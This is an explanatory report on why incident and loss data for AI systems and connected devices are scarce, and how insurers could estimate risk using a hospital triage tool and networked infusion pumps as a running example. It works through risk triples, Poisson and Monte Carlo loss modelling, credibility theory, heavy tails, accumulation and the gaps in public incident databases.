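# Incident and loss data for AI and connected-device risk: why it is scarce and how it could be supplied

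## What a risk estimate needs and who needs it

Incident and loss data are records of what went wrong, how often, among how many users, and at what cost. Insurers, engineers and regulators use them to quantify risk. Records are plentiful for old and common risks, so a motor insurer can draw on decades of claims. But few exist for artificial intelligence (AI) systems and networked devices, and private firms hold most of them.

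Suppose a hospital asks an insurer to cover harm from two recent purchases. One is an AI triage tool that uses the symptoms and vital signs of patients arriving in the emergency department to rank how urgently each needs a doctor. The other is several hundred infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed drugs into a vein at a set rate. The pumps receive their software and dose limits over the hospital's network.

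The hospital has good reason to ask. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most US states the health care provider is liable when an AI tool fails. In England, NHS Resolution, which indemnifies public hospitals against negligence claims, already covers care that involves AI and mentions triage as one use of AI. It expects patients to sue the hospital far more often than the developer.

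To set a premium from evidence, the insurer's underwriter (the person who decides which risks to accept and at what price) would want at least these numbers:

- how many patients the tool will rank in a year, and how many hours the pumps will run
- how often the tool ranks a seriously ill patient too low, and how often staff miss the error
- how often a pump of this model stops or gives a wrong dose
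- what the resulting claims cost, including the rare very large ones
- how far the last software version changed any of this
- how many of the insurer's other customers run the same tool or the same pump software

The hospital can supply the first item, but it mostly cannot get the rest. For AI in health care generally, *From model failure to system harm*, a review of the evidence, finds no estimate of harm that compares the number of injuries with the number of uses. For the pumps, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects failure reports, as it does for all medical devices. But the agency warns in its *Device Adverse Event Overview* that these reports cannot show how common an event is, because some events go unreported and the FDA does not know how often the devices are used.

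The underwriter's colleagues could not help much either. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members in mid-2025 because the market had no claims data on AI. It received 144 responses, nearly all from underwriters, and published the resulting scores as opinion. Many respondents complained that the questions were hard to answer.

### Incidents, exposure and losses

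An *incident* is an event in which an AI system or connected device contributed to harm or loss. For example, a triage tool ranks a patient with sepsis as non-urgent, nobody notices, and the patient collapses in the waiting room. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The same wrong ranking would be a near miss if a nurse overrode it in time.

In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) made the same distinction for the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose definition of an AI system many governments use. They count an event as an "AI incident" only if it causes actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They class near misses as "AI hazards". Their definition of an incident is broader than most insurers would want, because it can include a breach of copyright during a model's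 training, before the model has any users.

Near misses are worth counting because the tool has the same fault as in a harmful incident, and the patient escaped harm only because a nurse caught the error. People seem to report few of them. According to *From model failure to system harm*, 16% of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning described actual harm and 4% described near misses. If staff catch most errors, reports of near misses should outnumber reports of harm.

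*Exposure* is the amount of use that could have produced incidents. Three misranked patients suggest a much higher risk at a clinic that sees 2,000 people a year than at a hospital that sees 200,000. *Frequency* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and somebody has to choose the unit. A hospital that keeps half its pumps in storage will look safer than it is if incidents are counted per pump owned rather than per hour of infusion.

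*Severity* is the size of the loss when an incident happens, usually measured in money. For AI it varies enormously. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a loss of 812 Canadian dollars over Air Canada's chatbot with a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI-written search summaries. In both cases, a system presented false statements as fact. The $110 million is the amount claimed rather than paid, so the real spread may be narrower, but an average of the two figures would still not be useful.

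*Loss data* tie individual incidents to what they cost. A newspaper story about a triage error records an incident, but it becomes loss data only when someone adds the settlement and legal fees. A risk estimate ultimately needs *probabilistic data*, which combine incidents, exposure and costs in a form that lets an analyst work out how likely losses are and how large. *AI Security and Cyber Risk in IoT Systems* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2024) states that no such data exist for connected devices, on either likelihood or consequences. Modellers sometimes produce estimates anyway, as Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2021) complained in *Epistemological Equation for Analysing Uncontrollable States in Complex Systems*.

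### Risk as a set of triples

The standard definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, two consultants who drew many of their examples from nuclear power. A risk analysis, they argued, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer makes one line of a list: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole list:

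R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Engineering students still learn it as the general definition, for example in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, and Radanliev and colleagues apply it to connected devices. For the hospital, the list might begin like this.

| Scenario | Records that bear on its probability | Records that bear on its consequence |
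|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks a seriously ill patient too low and staff miss it | Wrong rankings and overrides, per patient ranked | Patient outcomes, settlements, legal costs |
| A pump gives a wrong dose after a software update | Dosing faults by software version, per hour of infusion | The same, plus the cost of taking pumps out of use |
| An intruder or a fault cuts all the pumps off from the network | Attacks and outages, per hospital per year | Extra staff, postponed treatment, injuries |
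| A new version of the tool misranks patients at every hospital that runs it | Faulty releases, per release | Claims from all those hospitals at once |
| Anything nobody has thought of | How often surprises have happened so far | Unknown |

Kaplan and Garrick added the last line, a category for every scenario not already listed. Critics of a well-known reactor safety study had objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and added the category so that analysts would have to give it a probability and defend the number.

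They also objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". Multiplying gives an average loss, which is useful for setting a premium but doesn't distinguish a rare catastrophe from frequent small losses. A loss of $10,000 every year and a loss of $10 million once in a thousand years have the same average, but only the second can ruin a small insurer. Radanliev and colleagues still give the multiplication and the set of triples one after the other, as if they were the same thing.

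Kaplan and Garrick called a list of scenarios and consequences without probabilities a hazard. (The OECD uses "AI hazard" to mean an event that could plausibly have led to harm.) Many published lists of AI dangers are hazards in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, so an underwriter cannot price from them.

The *p* in each triple needs careful reading because Kaplan and Garrick distinguished "frequency", which can be measured over repeated trials, from "probability", which is a degree of belief given what a person knows. Risk therefore depends on who is assessing it. In their example, a man in Los Angeles would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox, but whoever had put a rattlesnake in it knew otherwise. Similarly, the developer of the triage tool may know of forty wrong rankings at other hospitals, while the insurer may have heard of none. Both can reason well and still assign very different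 probabilities to the same scenario.

### Why AI and connected devices belong together

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and NHS Resolution repeats this definition in its guidance. A connected device, part of the "Internet of Things" (IoT), is a physical object with sensors or controls that communicates over a network. A connected infusion pump may contain no AI, and an AI triage tool may be purely software, but their risks should still be treated together for three reasons.

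AI and connected devices are often parts of one machine. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list, which range from implants and imaging equipment to standalone software. Where the AI is separate, it may still depend on devices for its input. Radanliev and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters a health monitor's readings in transit, so that a sound algorithm makes a dangerous prediction. An investigator would then have to decide whether to attribute the incident to the monitor, the network or the AI, and two investigators might well decide differently.

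Both also change after purchase, because their makers update the software. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis that found version updates in 44.9% of the radiology AI devices it covered. A record of the triage tool's errors describes the version that made them, and an update may have fixed the fault or introduced another. A building insurer has less of this problem, because it can assume that a brick wall will burn next year much as it did last year.

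One defect in a shared component can also cause many losses at once, which insurers call *accumulation*. Thousands of hospitals, banks and employers may run products built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model that other firms adapt), and many owners may have pumps with the same firmware (the software built into a device). Insurance pools losses that occur independently, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists this independence among the conditions for a risk to be insurable. CSIS compares the danger to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a defect in ordinary software caused many losses at once.

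Systems that share a component are not necessarily equally risky. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that two products built on one foundation model can fail in completely different ways, depending on their safeguards and setting. For an underwriter, other hospitals' experience may therefore be a poor guide to this hospital's everyday errors, but a single bad release could still affect all of them at once.

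### Who uses the estimates

Insurers decide whether to cover a risk, at what premium and up to what limit. Without figures on the risk, they tend to limit cover or refuse it. By April 2026, US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to press reports that CSIS cites. Approval allows an insurer to use the exclusion but does not require it to, and AIG, which obtained approval, has said it has no current plans to use it. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, with limits of at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. To offer higher limits, they would need to know how large extreme losses could be and how much they could lose if many customers claimed at once, which an average loss does not show.

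The hospital is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system, and must instead choose its safeguards. It could pay a nurse to check every ranking, put the pumps on a separate network, or require the supplier to carry its own insurance. To decide, it needs to know how much difference each safeguard makes. It also needs a baseline, because nurses working without the tool misrank patients too. Kaplan and Garrick similarly argued that analysts should also assess the risks of the alternatives to reactors.

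Regulators need an absolute risk figure to compare with a limit. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which developers of advanced AI model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators check the results against a tolerance threshold before they certify a system for use. How much risk to tolerate is a political choice, which Touzet and colleagues leave to policymakers. Regulators could not apply a threshold of, say, one death per million patients if nobody could tell whether a triage tool causes one death per million or fifty.

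The *developer*, the organisation that builds the system, uses estimates to decide what to fix first, whether a version is ready for release, and how much liability to accept. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, so the company can limit its loss without estimating it. Developers publish measurements of what their models can do, but Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is an input to a risk model and does not give the likelihood or amount of harm.

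### Missing records and unshared records

Some of the numbers on the underwriter's list have probably been recorded already, but the companies that hold them do not share them. The pump maker knows how many pumps it has sold and what complaints it has received. The tool's developer may log every ranking, and other insurers will have settled claims on hospital equipment.

Other data was never recorded. The Lloyd's Market Association found that underwriters often cannot tell whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business, because they collect little information about it. A hospital may attribute a death to sepsis without noting that software had moved the patient to the back of the queue. NHS Resolution warns that harm from an AI device may take years to come to light. It tells hospitals to record which tools and versions they use and when, which suggests that some do not.

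Some records are also too poor to use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's failure reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found empty columns and entries that were often vague, inaccurate or misleading.

Some loss histories cannot exist yet because the product is too new. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), had to assume the size of losses because there was no systematic claims data. Time will fill part of that gap, though perhaps less than insurers hope. The Tufts University article *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) cautions that past data will often be a weak guide to the most important future risks while the technology changes this fast.

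Whether data is withheld or was never recorded determines what any remedy can achieve. A law or contract can require a pump maker to share its complaint files. But if a hospital did not record which version of the tool ranked a patient in March, neither can help it give that information to its insurer in December, even if it is willing to.

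## From incident counts to a risk estimate

Suppose the hospital's insurer does find records from 250 other hospitals that each ran a similar triage tool for four years. That makes 1,000 system-years of exposure (a system-year is one tool in use for one year). The tools contributed to three incidents in that time. These figures are invented, but actuaries use the same method for cars and houses.

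The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected loss = exposure × frequency × mean severity

Three incidents in 1,000 system-years give a frequency of 0.003 per system-year. If the insurer covers 200 hospitals for a year and the average incident costs $400,000, it should expect to pay 200 × 0.003 × $400,000 = $240,000, or $1,200 per hospital.

Actuaries call the expected cost per unit of exposure the pure premium. *Credibility* (Mahler and Dean, 2001), a textbook chapter on how far to trust claims data, calculates it directly for 200 cars that produce $80,000 of claims in a year, which gives $400 per car. Multiplying frequency by severity gives the same answer when both come from the same records, but has the advantage that they can come from different sources. For example, an insurer may know little about how often triage tools fail but have decades of malpractice claims that show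 what a missed case of sepsis costs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends borrowing severities from comparable non-AI incidents in this way.

Customers pay more than the pure premium. The formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* multiplies the expected loss by adjustments for the system's design, the sector and accumulation, then divides by one minus the profit margin. With a 10% margin and no adjustments, an expected loss of $1,200 gives a premium of $1,333.

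### The spread of a year's losses

The insurer will rarely pay close to $240,000 in a year. Usually it will pay nothing, and occasionally millions. To decide how much capital to hold, it needs the probability of each possible annual total.

Modellers usually start with the number of incidents, which they assume follows a Poisson distribution. This distribution gives the probability of each possible number of events in a period when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If the average number per period is λ, the probability of exactly *k* events is e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!. Here λ is 200 × 0.003 = 0.6, so the probability of no incidents is 55%, of one 33%, of two 10%, and of three or more 2%.

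The estimate also needs a distribution for the cost of each incident. A common choice is the lognormal, which produces many modest losses and a few very large ones. It is defined by its mean, here $400,000, and its coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. With a CV of 3, half of all incidents cost less than about $126,000, and the few very large losses raise the mean to $400,000.

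No simple formula combines the two distributions, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, which means generating many imaginary years at random:

1. Draw a number of incidents from the Poisson distribution.
2. Draw a cost for each incident from the lognormal distribution.
3. Add up the costs to get the year's loss.
4. Repeat 100,000 times and sort the years from cheapest to dearest.

The average of the simulated years is about $240,000, as expected. The insurer can also read off the *value-at-risk* (VaR), the loss that a year has only a chosen small probability of exceeding. The 95% VaR is about $1.1 million and the 99% VaR about $3.4 million, so one year in a hundred should cost more than fourteen times the average.

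One year in a hundred will bring losses above the 99% VaR, possibly far above it. Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2018), in *Future developments in cyber risk assessment for the internet of things*, therefore misdescribe VaR when they call it the "maximum possible loss" over a period. For a single hospital, the 99% VaR is zero because the chance of any incident in a year is only 0.3%, but the hospital could still face a claim for millions.

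### FAIR and Cyber VaR

Two methods for expressing cyber risk in money use the same inputs. In FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), an analyst estimates how often loss events will happen in a year and how much each will cost. The analyst can split the frequency estimate into how often attackers try and how often they succeed. Cyber VaR, which the World Economic Forum and Deloitte promote, applies value-at-risk to losses from cyber incidents over a set period.

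Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2020), in *Future developments in standardisation of cyber risk in the Internet of Things*, compared Cyber VaR with RiskLens, a commercial product based on FAIR, and found that the two have Monte Carlo simulation in common. RiskLens uses BetaPERT distributions. For each input, the analyst gives a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and the software draws a smooth curve through them. The simulation runs equally well whether these values come from claims records or from an expert's judgement.

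Neither method supplies the missing data. In their 2018 paper, Radanliev and colleagues objected that Cyber VaR needs the mean, median and standard deviation of recorded losses, which nobody had. They still proposed a 12-month VaR for connected devices, but had to use a count of vulnerable devices in their worked example. About 310,000 people had scanned their home or office networks with a free tool, which flagged 4.5% of the devices as easy to hack. The paper used that share as its measure of risk for all 8.4 billion connected things then in use. But the share of vulnerable devices doesn't measure how many devices attackers broke into in a year, or what those break-ins cost.

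The same paper shows how much the choice of exposure matters. Radanliev and colleagues divide 600,000 infected network cameras by the number of connected devices of every kind, from cars to light bulbs, although the malware could infect only cameras. They admit this flaw. An insurer of cameras would need to divide by the number of cameras, which would give a much higher rate. The results also seem to be in different units. The paper gives 0.0714 for the 600,000 cameras and 0.0021 for 18 million devices that another program destroyed, so the attack that hit thirty times as many devices appears to have the lower rate.

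### What three incidents can establish

The simulation treated 0.003 as the true frequency, but by chance the count could easily have been one or six instead of three. An exact Poisson interval gives the range of frequencies compatible with the count. At the lower limit of a 95% interval, the chance of three or more incidents is 2.5%, and at the upper limit, the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%. For three incidents in 1,000 system-years, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 incidents per 1,000 system-years.

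The insurer's expected loss could therefore be anywhere from $50,000 to $700,000 a year, and the 99% VaR anywhere from about $1 million to more than $6 million. Even these ranges assume that the severity figures are right and that hospitals reported every incident.

A record with no incidents also limits how high the true frequency is likely to be. If the true frequency is *f*, the chance of seeing no incidents in *n* system-years is e^(−nf). That chance falls to 5% when nf is about 3, so the data rule out frequencies above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators prefer this "rule of three" to rates from voluntary reports when a side effect never appeared in trials. The rule gives an upper limit rather than a best guess, so it can make a rare side effect look more common than it is.

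If the 1,000 system-years had produced no incidents, the frequency could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, which is what the insurer estimated from three incidents. To show that a triage tool causes fewer than one death per million patients, its developer would need about three million patients with no deaths from the tool, and someone would have to have looked for such deaths. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

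### Adding what the insurer already believes

An insurer usually has some relevant experience, perhaps from failures of similar software, that it can combine with the new incident count. It usually does this with a *gamma prior*, a probability distribution over possible incident frequencies that works as if the insurer had already seen a certain number of incidents in a certain amount of exposure.

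Suppose earlier experience is worth 2 incidents in 500 system-years, or 4 per 1,000. The update, which *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* derives from Bayes' theorem, is simple addition:

(2 + 3) / (500 + 1,000) = 5 / 1,500 ≈ 3.3 per 1,000

The 95% range narrows to between 1.1 and 6.8 per 1,000. The estimate is a weighted average, and the new data get two-thirds of the weight because they make up 1,000 of the 1,500 system-years.

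The narrower range is only as reliable as the prior. If the earlier software failed for different reasons, the insurer has added 500 system-years of irrelevant experience, and the calculation won't reveal the error. An overconfident prior is worse because it can outweigh new data. Had the insurer treated its experience as worth 20 incidents in 5,000 system-years, the estimate would have been 3.8 per 1,000, and it would still have been 3.3 if no new incidents had occurred.

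### How many claims are enough

Actuaries also have an older rule for deciding when a count is reliable by itself. A Poisson count with an average of *n* has a standard deviation of √n, so its typical error relative to the average is 1/√n. Halving that error takes four times as many claims.

The rule requires the count to fall within 5% of its true average with 90% probability. For large counts the Poisson distribution is close to a normal (bell) curve, and 90% of a normal curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. So 1.645 × √n must be no more than 0.05 × n, which gives:

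n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

At 3 incidents per 1,000 system-years, it would take about 361,000 system-years to observe 1,082 claims, or more than 1,400 years for the 250 hospitals in the example. Mahler and Dean make the same conversion for home insurance, where a rate of 4 claims per 100 houses a year lowers the requirement to 27,000 house-years.

The 5% and 90% are conventions, and Mahler and Dean concede that choosing them is somewhat arbitrary. An insurer that accepts an estimate within 30% needs only 30 claims, or about 10,000 system-years. That is still ten times what the example provides, but a large group of insurers might collect it. The 1,082-claim standard shows how much data a mature line of insurance has, and a first rough price for AI cover can be based on far less.

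An actuary who has fewer claims than the standard requires gives the data partial weight, equal to the square root of the share of required claims collected. Three claims out of 1,082 get a weight of √(3/1,082), or about 5%, and the insurer's previous rate gets the other 95%. With the gamma prior, the same three incidents got a weight of two-thirds. The weights differ so much because the older, square-root rule ignores how reliable the previous rate was. A 5% weight makes sense if that rate rests on something like 18,000 system-years of experience. Insurers may well have a rate that reliable for carpenters' injuries, one of Mahler and Dean's examples, but they don't have one for a triage tool. The Bayesian method therefore suits AI better, provided the insurer is honest about how weak its prior is.

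The 1,082 claims also cover frequency alone. To estimate total losses the insurer has to allow for varying claim sizes as well. If claims have mean size μ and standard deviation *s*, and sizes don't depend on the number of claims, a total of *n* expected claims has mean nμ and variance n(μ² + s²). Its typical relative error is therefore √((1 + CV²)/n) rather than √(1/n), and the standard becomes:

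n = 1,082 × (1 + CV²)

A CV of 3 multiplies the requirement by ten, to about 10,800 claims. At the example's frequency that is 3.6 million system-years.

Insurers often cap each loss before doing the calculation, which lowers the CV and so reduces the number of records they need. The capped average is steadier, but it leaves out the amount of each loss above the cap, and someone has to estimate that amount separately from even fewer records.

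### Heavy tails

More records of the same kind would reduce every uncertainty described so far at a known rate, but with very large losses that rate can be too slow to be useful.

In the triage example, the most expensive 5% of incidents account for about 45% of the expected cost. A record of three incidents has an 86% chance of containing none of these. In that case, the insurer would probably underestimate the mean severity and see no sign of the error in its files.

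When an extreme loss does occur, it can dominate the average. If an insurer has paid 1,000 chatbot claims of $10,000 each and then pays one of $110 million, the amount claimed from Google over its search summaries, the mean rises from $10,000 to about $120,000. Neither figure is a good guide to next year, because the mean now depends almost entirely on how often such a large claim occurs, and the insurer has seen only one.

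The lognormal has a finite variance, but some losses follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a loss *x* falls in proportion to x^(−α). If α is 2 or less, the variance and the CV are infinite, so no number of claims meets the actuaries' standard. The sample average still converges if α is above 1, but slowly. With α = 1.5, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many claims, compared with 100 times when the variance is finite. If α is 1 or less, there is no finite average to estimate.

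Nobody knows which description fits AI losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports signs that the tail is getting heavier, as the worst cases have moved from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. It also estimates that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, because recorded incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year. The paper cautions that these data are too noisy for strong conclusions. If both trends are real, an insurer that tracked only frequency would think the risk was shrinking, even though the expected loss might be growing.

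More data therefore only partly helps with heavy tails. A policy limit helps the insurer more quickly, because a $25 million limit guarantees that its losses have a finite variance. The hospital bears any loss above the limit, so it remains uncertain about extreme losses.

### Change over time

Every calculation above assumes that next year's frequency will resemble last year's, which is doubtful for software. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Data* (2026) explains that standard pricing models work less well for cyber risk than for other property and casualty insurance. Insurers new to the market have few records, and those that have sold cover for years have records of a risk that has since changed. When a company fixes one weakness, attackers may look for another. AI may be changing even faster. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of task that AI agents can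 complete unaided doubles about every four months.

Analysts can allow for this by discounting old records. Suppose the insurer collects 1,000 system-years annually and gives each year's records half the weight of the next year's. The weighted total is 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, which never exceeds 2,000. At 3 incidents per 1,000 system-years, that is equivalent to at most six incidents, so the insurer can't reach 1,082 by collecting data for longer.

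Collecting from more systems at once could, in principle, meet the standard. With the same discounting, yearly reports from about 180,000 hospitals would be enough. No insurer covers close to that many, but the calculation shows why records from many firms in one year are more useful than records from one firm over many years. The discounting also makes speed important, since a claim that takes three years to settle would have an eighth of its original weight when it reached the insurer.

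Severity data may stay useful longer than frequency data. A court has little reason to base compensation for a death on which version of the tool was running. But the American Academy of Actuaries warns that an old cyber incident might cost far more today because of privacy laws passed since. Analysts can adjust for a law they know about more easily than for a new model version, because they can't look up how the new version will fail.

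### Accumulation

The Poisson model also assumes that incidents are independent. They are not independent when customers share AI models or firmware, and even a weak correlation between customers has a severe effect on an insurer.

Let each of *n* customers have a yearly loss with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two customers' losses. The variance of the total is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², because each customer contributes its own variance and each pair contributes a shared part. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per customer:

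σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

As *n* grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ². If losses are independent, ρ is zero, and the insurer can make the average loss as predictable as it likes by selling more policies. If losses are positively correlated, the variance of the average never falls below ρσ², however many policies the insurer sells.

In the triage example, one hospital's yearly loss has a mean of $1,200 and a standard deviation of about $69,300. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss per hospital.

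| Hospitals insured | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $69,300 | $69,300 |
| 100 | $6,930 | $9,770 |
| 10,000 | $693 | $6,960 |
| 1,000,000 | $69 | $6,930 |

With a correlation of only 0.01, the uncertainty stays at nearly six times the expected loss even with a million customers. A faulty release that struck once in a thousand years and cost every hospital $220,000 would be enough to produce that correlation, and no claims history would be long enough to reveal it.

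Correlation also reduces what the insurer can learn from a large pool. With ρ = 0.01, one year of records from any number of hospitals gives no more evidence about the long-run average loss than 100 (1/ρ) independent hospitals would. Pooling across firms, which helped with records that go out of date, doesn't help much here because all the firms share the same good or bad year. Analysts can solve part of the problem by separating everyday errors, which are closer to independent, from failures that struck many customers together. They can then estimate the everyday errors well from a large pool, though they still learn almost nothing from it about how often the rare shared failures happen.

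For AI, ρ is unknown. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the foundation models behind more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud providers supply about 60% of the computing they run on. A court ruling that widened liability could also raise the cost of claims everywhere at once. But each model company sells several models that fail in different ways, and most firms that build on them keep a second supplier ready. The paper rates accumulation from AI as low or manageable at present and predicts that this will change quickly.

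More loss data cannot reduce ρσ², because that term comes from customers depending on the same systems. But with an inventory of which customers run which model or firmware, the insurer can limit how many policies depend on one component, or buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against that component's failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider. This protects the insurer, but the hospital would then have no cover if a bad release misranked patients everywhere on the same day.

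## What public databases record and what they cannot show

The hospital's insurer could start with public records. Several organisations publish databases of AI incidents, and security researchers publish data on attacks against connected devices. The AI databases contain thousands of entries, but most come from news stories, so their counts depend on what journalists cover as well as how often AI causes harm.

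### Where the entries come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers to submit articles, usually news stories they happen to have read. Editors then decide whether each one describes a new incident. *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that just 123 named contributors accounted for 4,932 of AIID's 5,866 submissions. The database had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

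The OECD's monitor (AIM) relies on software instead. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news platform, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model then classifies each group as an incident, a hazard (as the OECD defines it) or neither.

In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed more than 17,000 entries, many of which describe no harm. When Mengesha and colleagues checked earlier in the year, more than a third were hazards. The September entries include a warning from China's spy chief and an appeal by the UN human rights commissioner. The software also splits some incidents in two, because it groups articles only if they appear within four days of each other. Two entries dated 12 September both concern calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI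 to slow AI development.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another volunteer collection. Besides incidents, it accepts controversies, such as a public dispute over a system that has not yet injured anyone.

The AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from AIID. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) describes it as a project that sorts this crowdsourced database using a list of AI risks developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Seeing the same trend in both therefore gives an insurer no additional evidence.

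An AIID record gives a title, a description, a date, and the parties that allegedly built the system, used it or were harmed by it. AIM adds the country, the industry, the type of harm, the system's task and often its degree of autonomy. Neither standard record has a field for money lost or for how many people used the system without trouble.

Some AIID titles mention a sum. A woman in Ontario reportedly lost $14,000 to a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation) of the YouTuber MrBeast, and a man in Somerset reportedly lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake of the consumer journalist Martin Lewis. Scam victims sometimes tell reporters how much they lost, but hospitals rarely tell them what they paid to settle a claim. Few journalists would write about a $50 scam either, so the average published sum is a poor estimate of the average loss.

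### Why incidents and lawsuits give different pictures

In September 2026 the research organisation RAND published a study of AI insurance by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, who examined AIID and a database of AI lawsuits. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports their counts for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Of 713 incidents, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or the improper training of models.

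Read alone, the first count would lead an underwriter to worry about fake videos and the second about copyright, largely because the two databases have different criteria for including an entry.

Deepfakes are almost always public because their makers want people to see them, and once one is exposed, journalists have a story and images to publish with it. But the victim often has nobody to sue, because the maker may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. A publisher whose books were used to train a model can sue a well-known company with money, and it has lawyers and an existing claim under copyright law. Nobody outside the company saw the training happen, so others may first learn of it from the lawsuit.

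The two databases also count in different units. Training one model on millions of copyrighted works can lead to a single lawsuit, while a dozen deepfakes from one election can each get their own entry in AIID.

The hospital barely appears in either dataset, and Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, notes that this is true of businesses that merely deploy AI. They may have had few losses, they may have settled quietly, or their claims may still be on the way. The public counts are consistent with all three explanations. A triage tool that only ranks patients isn't generative AI, so its errors would fall outside both datasets.

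Estimating frequency and severity from different sources works when both describe the same kind of event. But an analyst who took frequencies from AIID and costs from the lawsuits would be multiplying the number of deepfakes by the cost of a copyright dispute.

### Six stages between an incident and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. If the triage tool ranks a patient with sepsis as non-urgent and the patient dies, for example, the incident would have to pass all six to be recorded there.

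1. Detection: someone has to notice the harm. Patients in emergency departments sometimes die whatever the staff do, so one more death may not stand out. Slow harms spread thinly over many people are even easier to miss.
2. Attribution: someone has to recognise that AI contributed. People can see that a chatbot is AI, but a ranking on a hospital screen looks like any other software.
3. Recording: someone has to write it down, and the record has to survive. Regulated industries do this more reliably than others.
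4. Disclosure: the record has to reach a person who will report it. The hospital fears a lawsuit and the developer fears for its sales, so the family may have to go to the press themselves. Articulate families with good lawyers are more likely to succeed.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. An article in a local paper in a language that no AIID volunteer reads may never get there.
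6. Scope: the event has to fit the database's definition. AIID accepts "near harm" as an incident, so it could include the case where a nurse caught the error. AIM would have to class that case as a hazard.

The incidents most likely to pass all six are sudden, dramatic and obviously about AI, with English-speaking victims. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and forces the company to make a statement. They contrast this with a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

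An incident must pass all six stages, so its overall chance of getting through is the product of the pass rates at each stage. If 76% of the incidents that reach each stage pass it, about 20% get through all six. If 46% pass each stage, only about 1% do. Neither pass rate would look alarming to someone who studied only one stage.

AIID's coverage of driverless cars can be checked against compulsory crash reports. Mengesha and colleagues found four matching AIID incidents in each of 2024 and 2025, while the number of crashes reported to the US road safety regulator rose from over 500 to about 1,000. AIID therefore had less than 1% of the crashes in either year and did not show the increase. Most of these crashes only damaged property, so AIID's volunteers had little reason to look for them, but insurers pay for property damage too.

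### From a capture rate to a range

The *capture rate* is the share of real incidents that reach a given database. If an insurer finds 30 public reports of triage errors and knows the capture rate *c*, it can estimate the true number:

incidents = reports / c

Thirty reports imply 150 incidents if the capture rate is 20%, and 3,000 if it is 1%. An insurer that knows only that the rate is between these values can narrow the total no further than 150 to 3,000 incidents.

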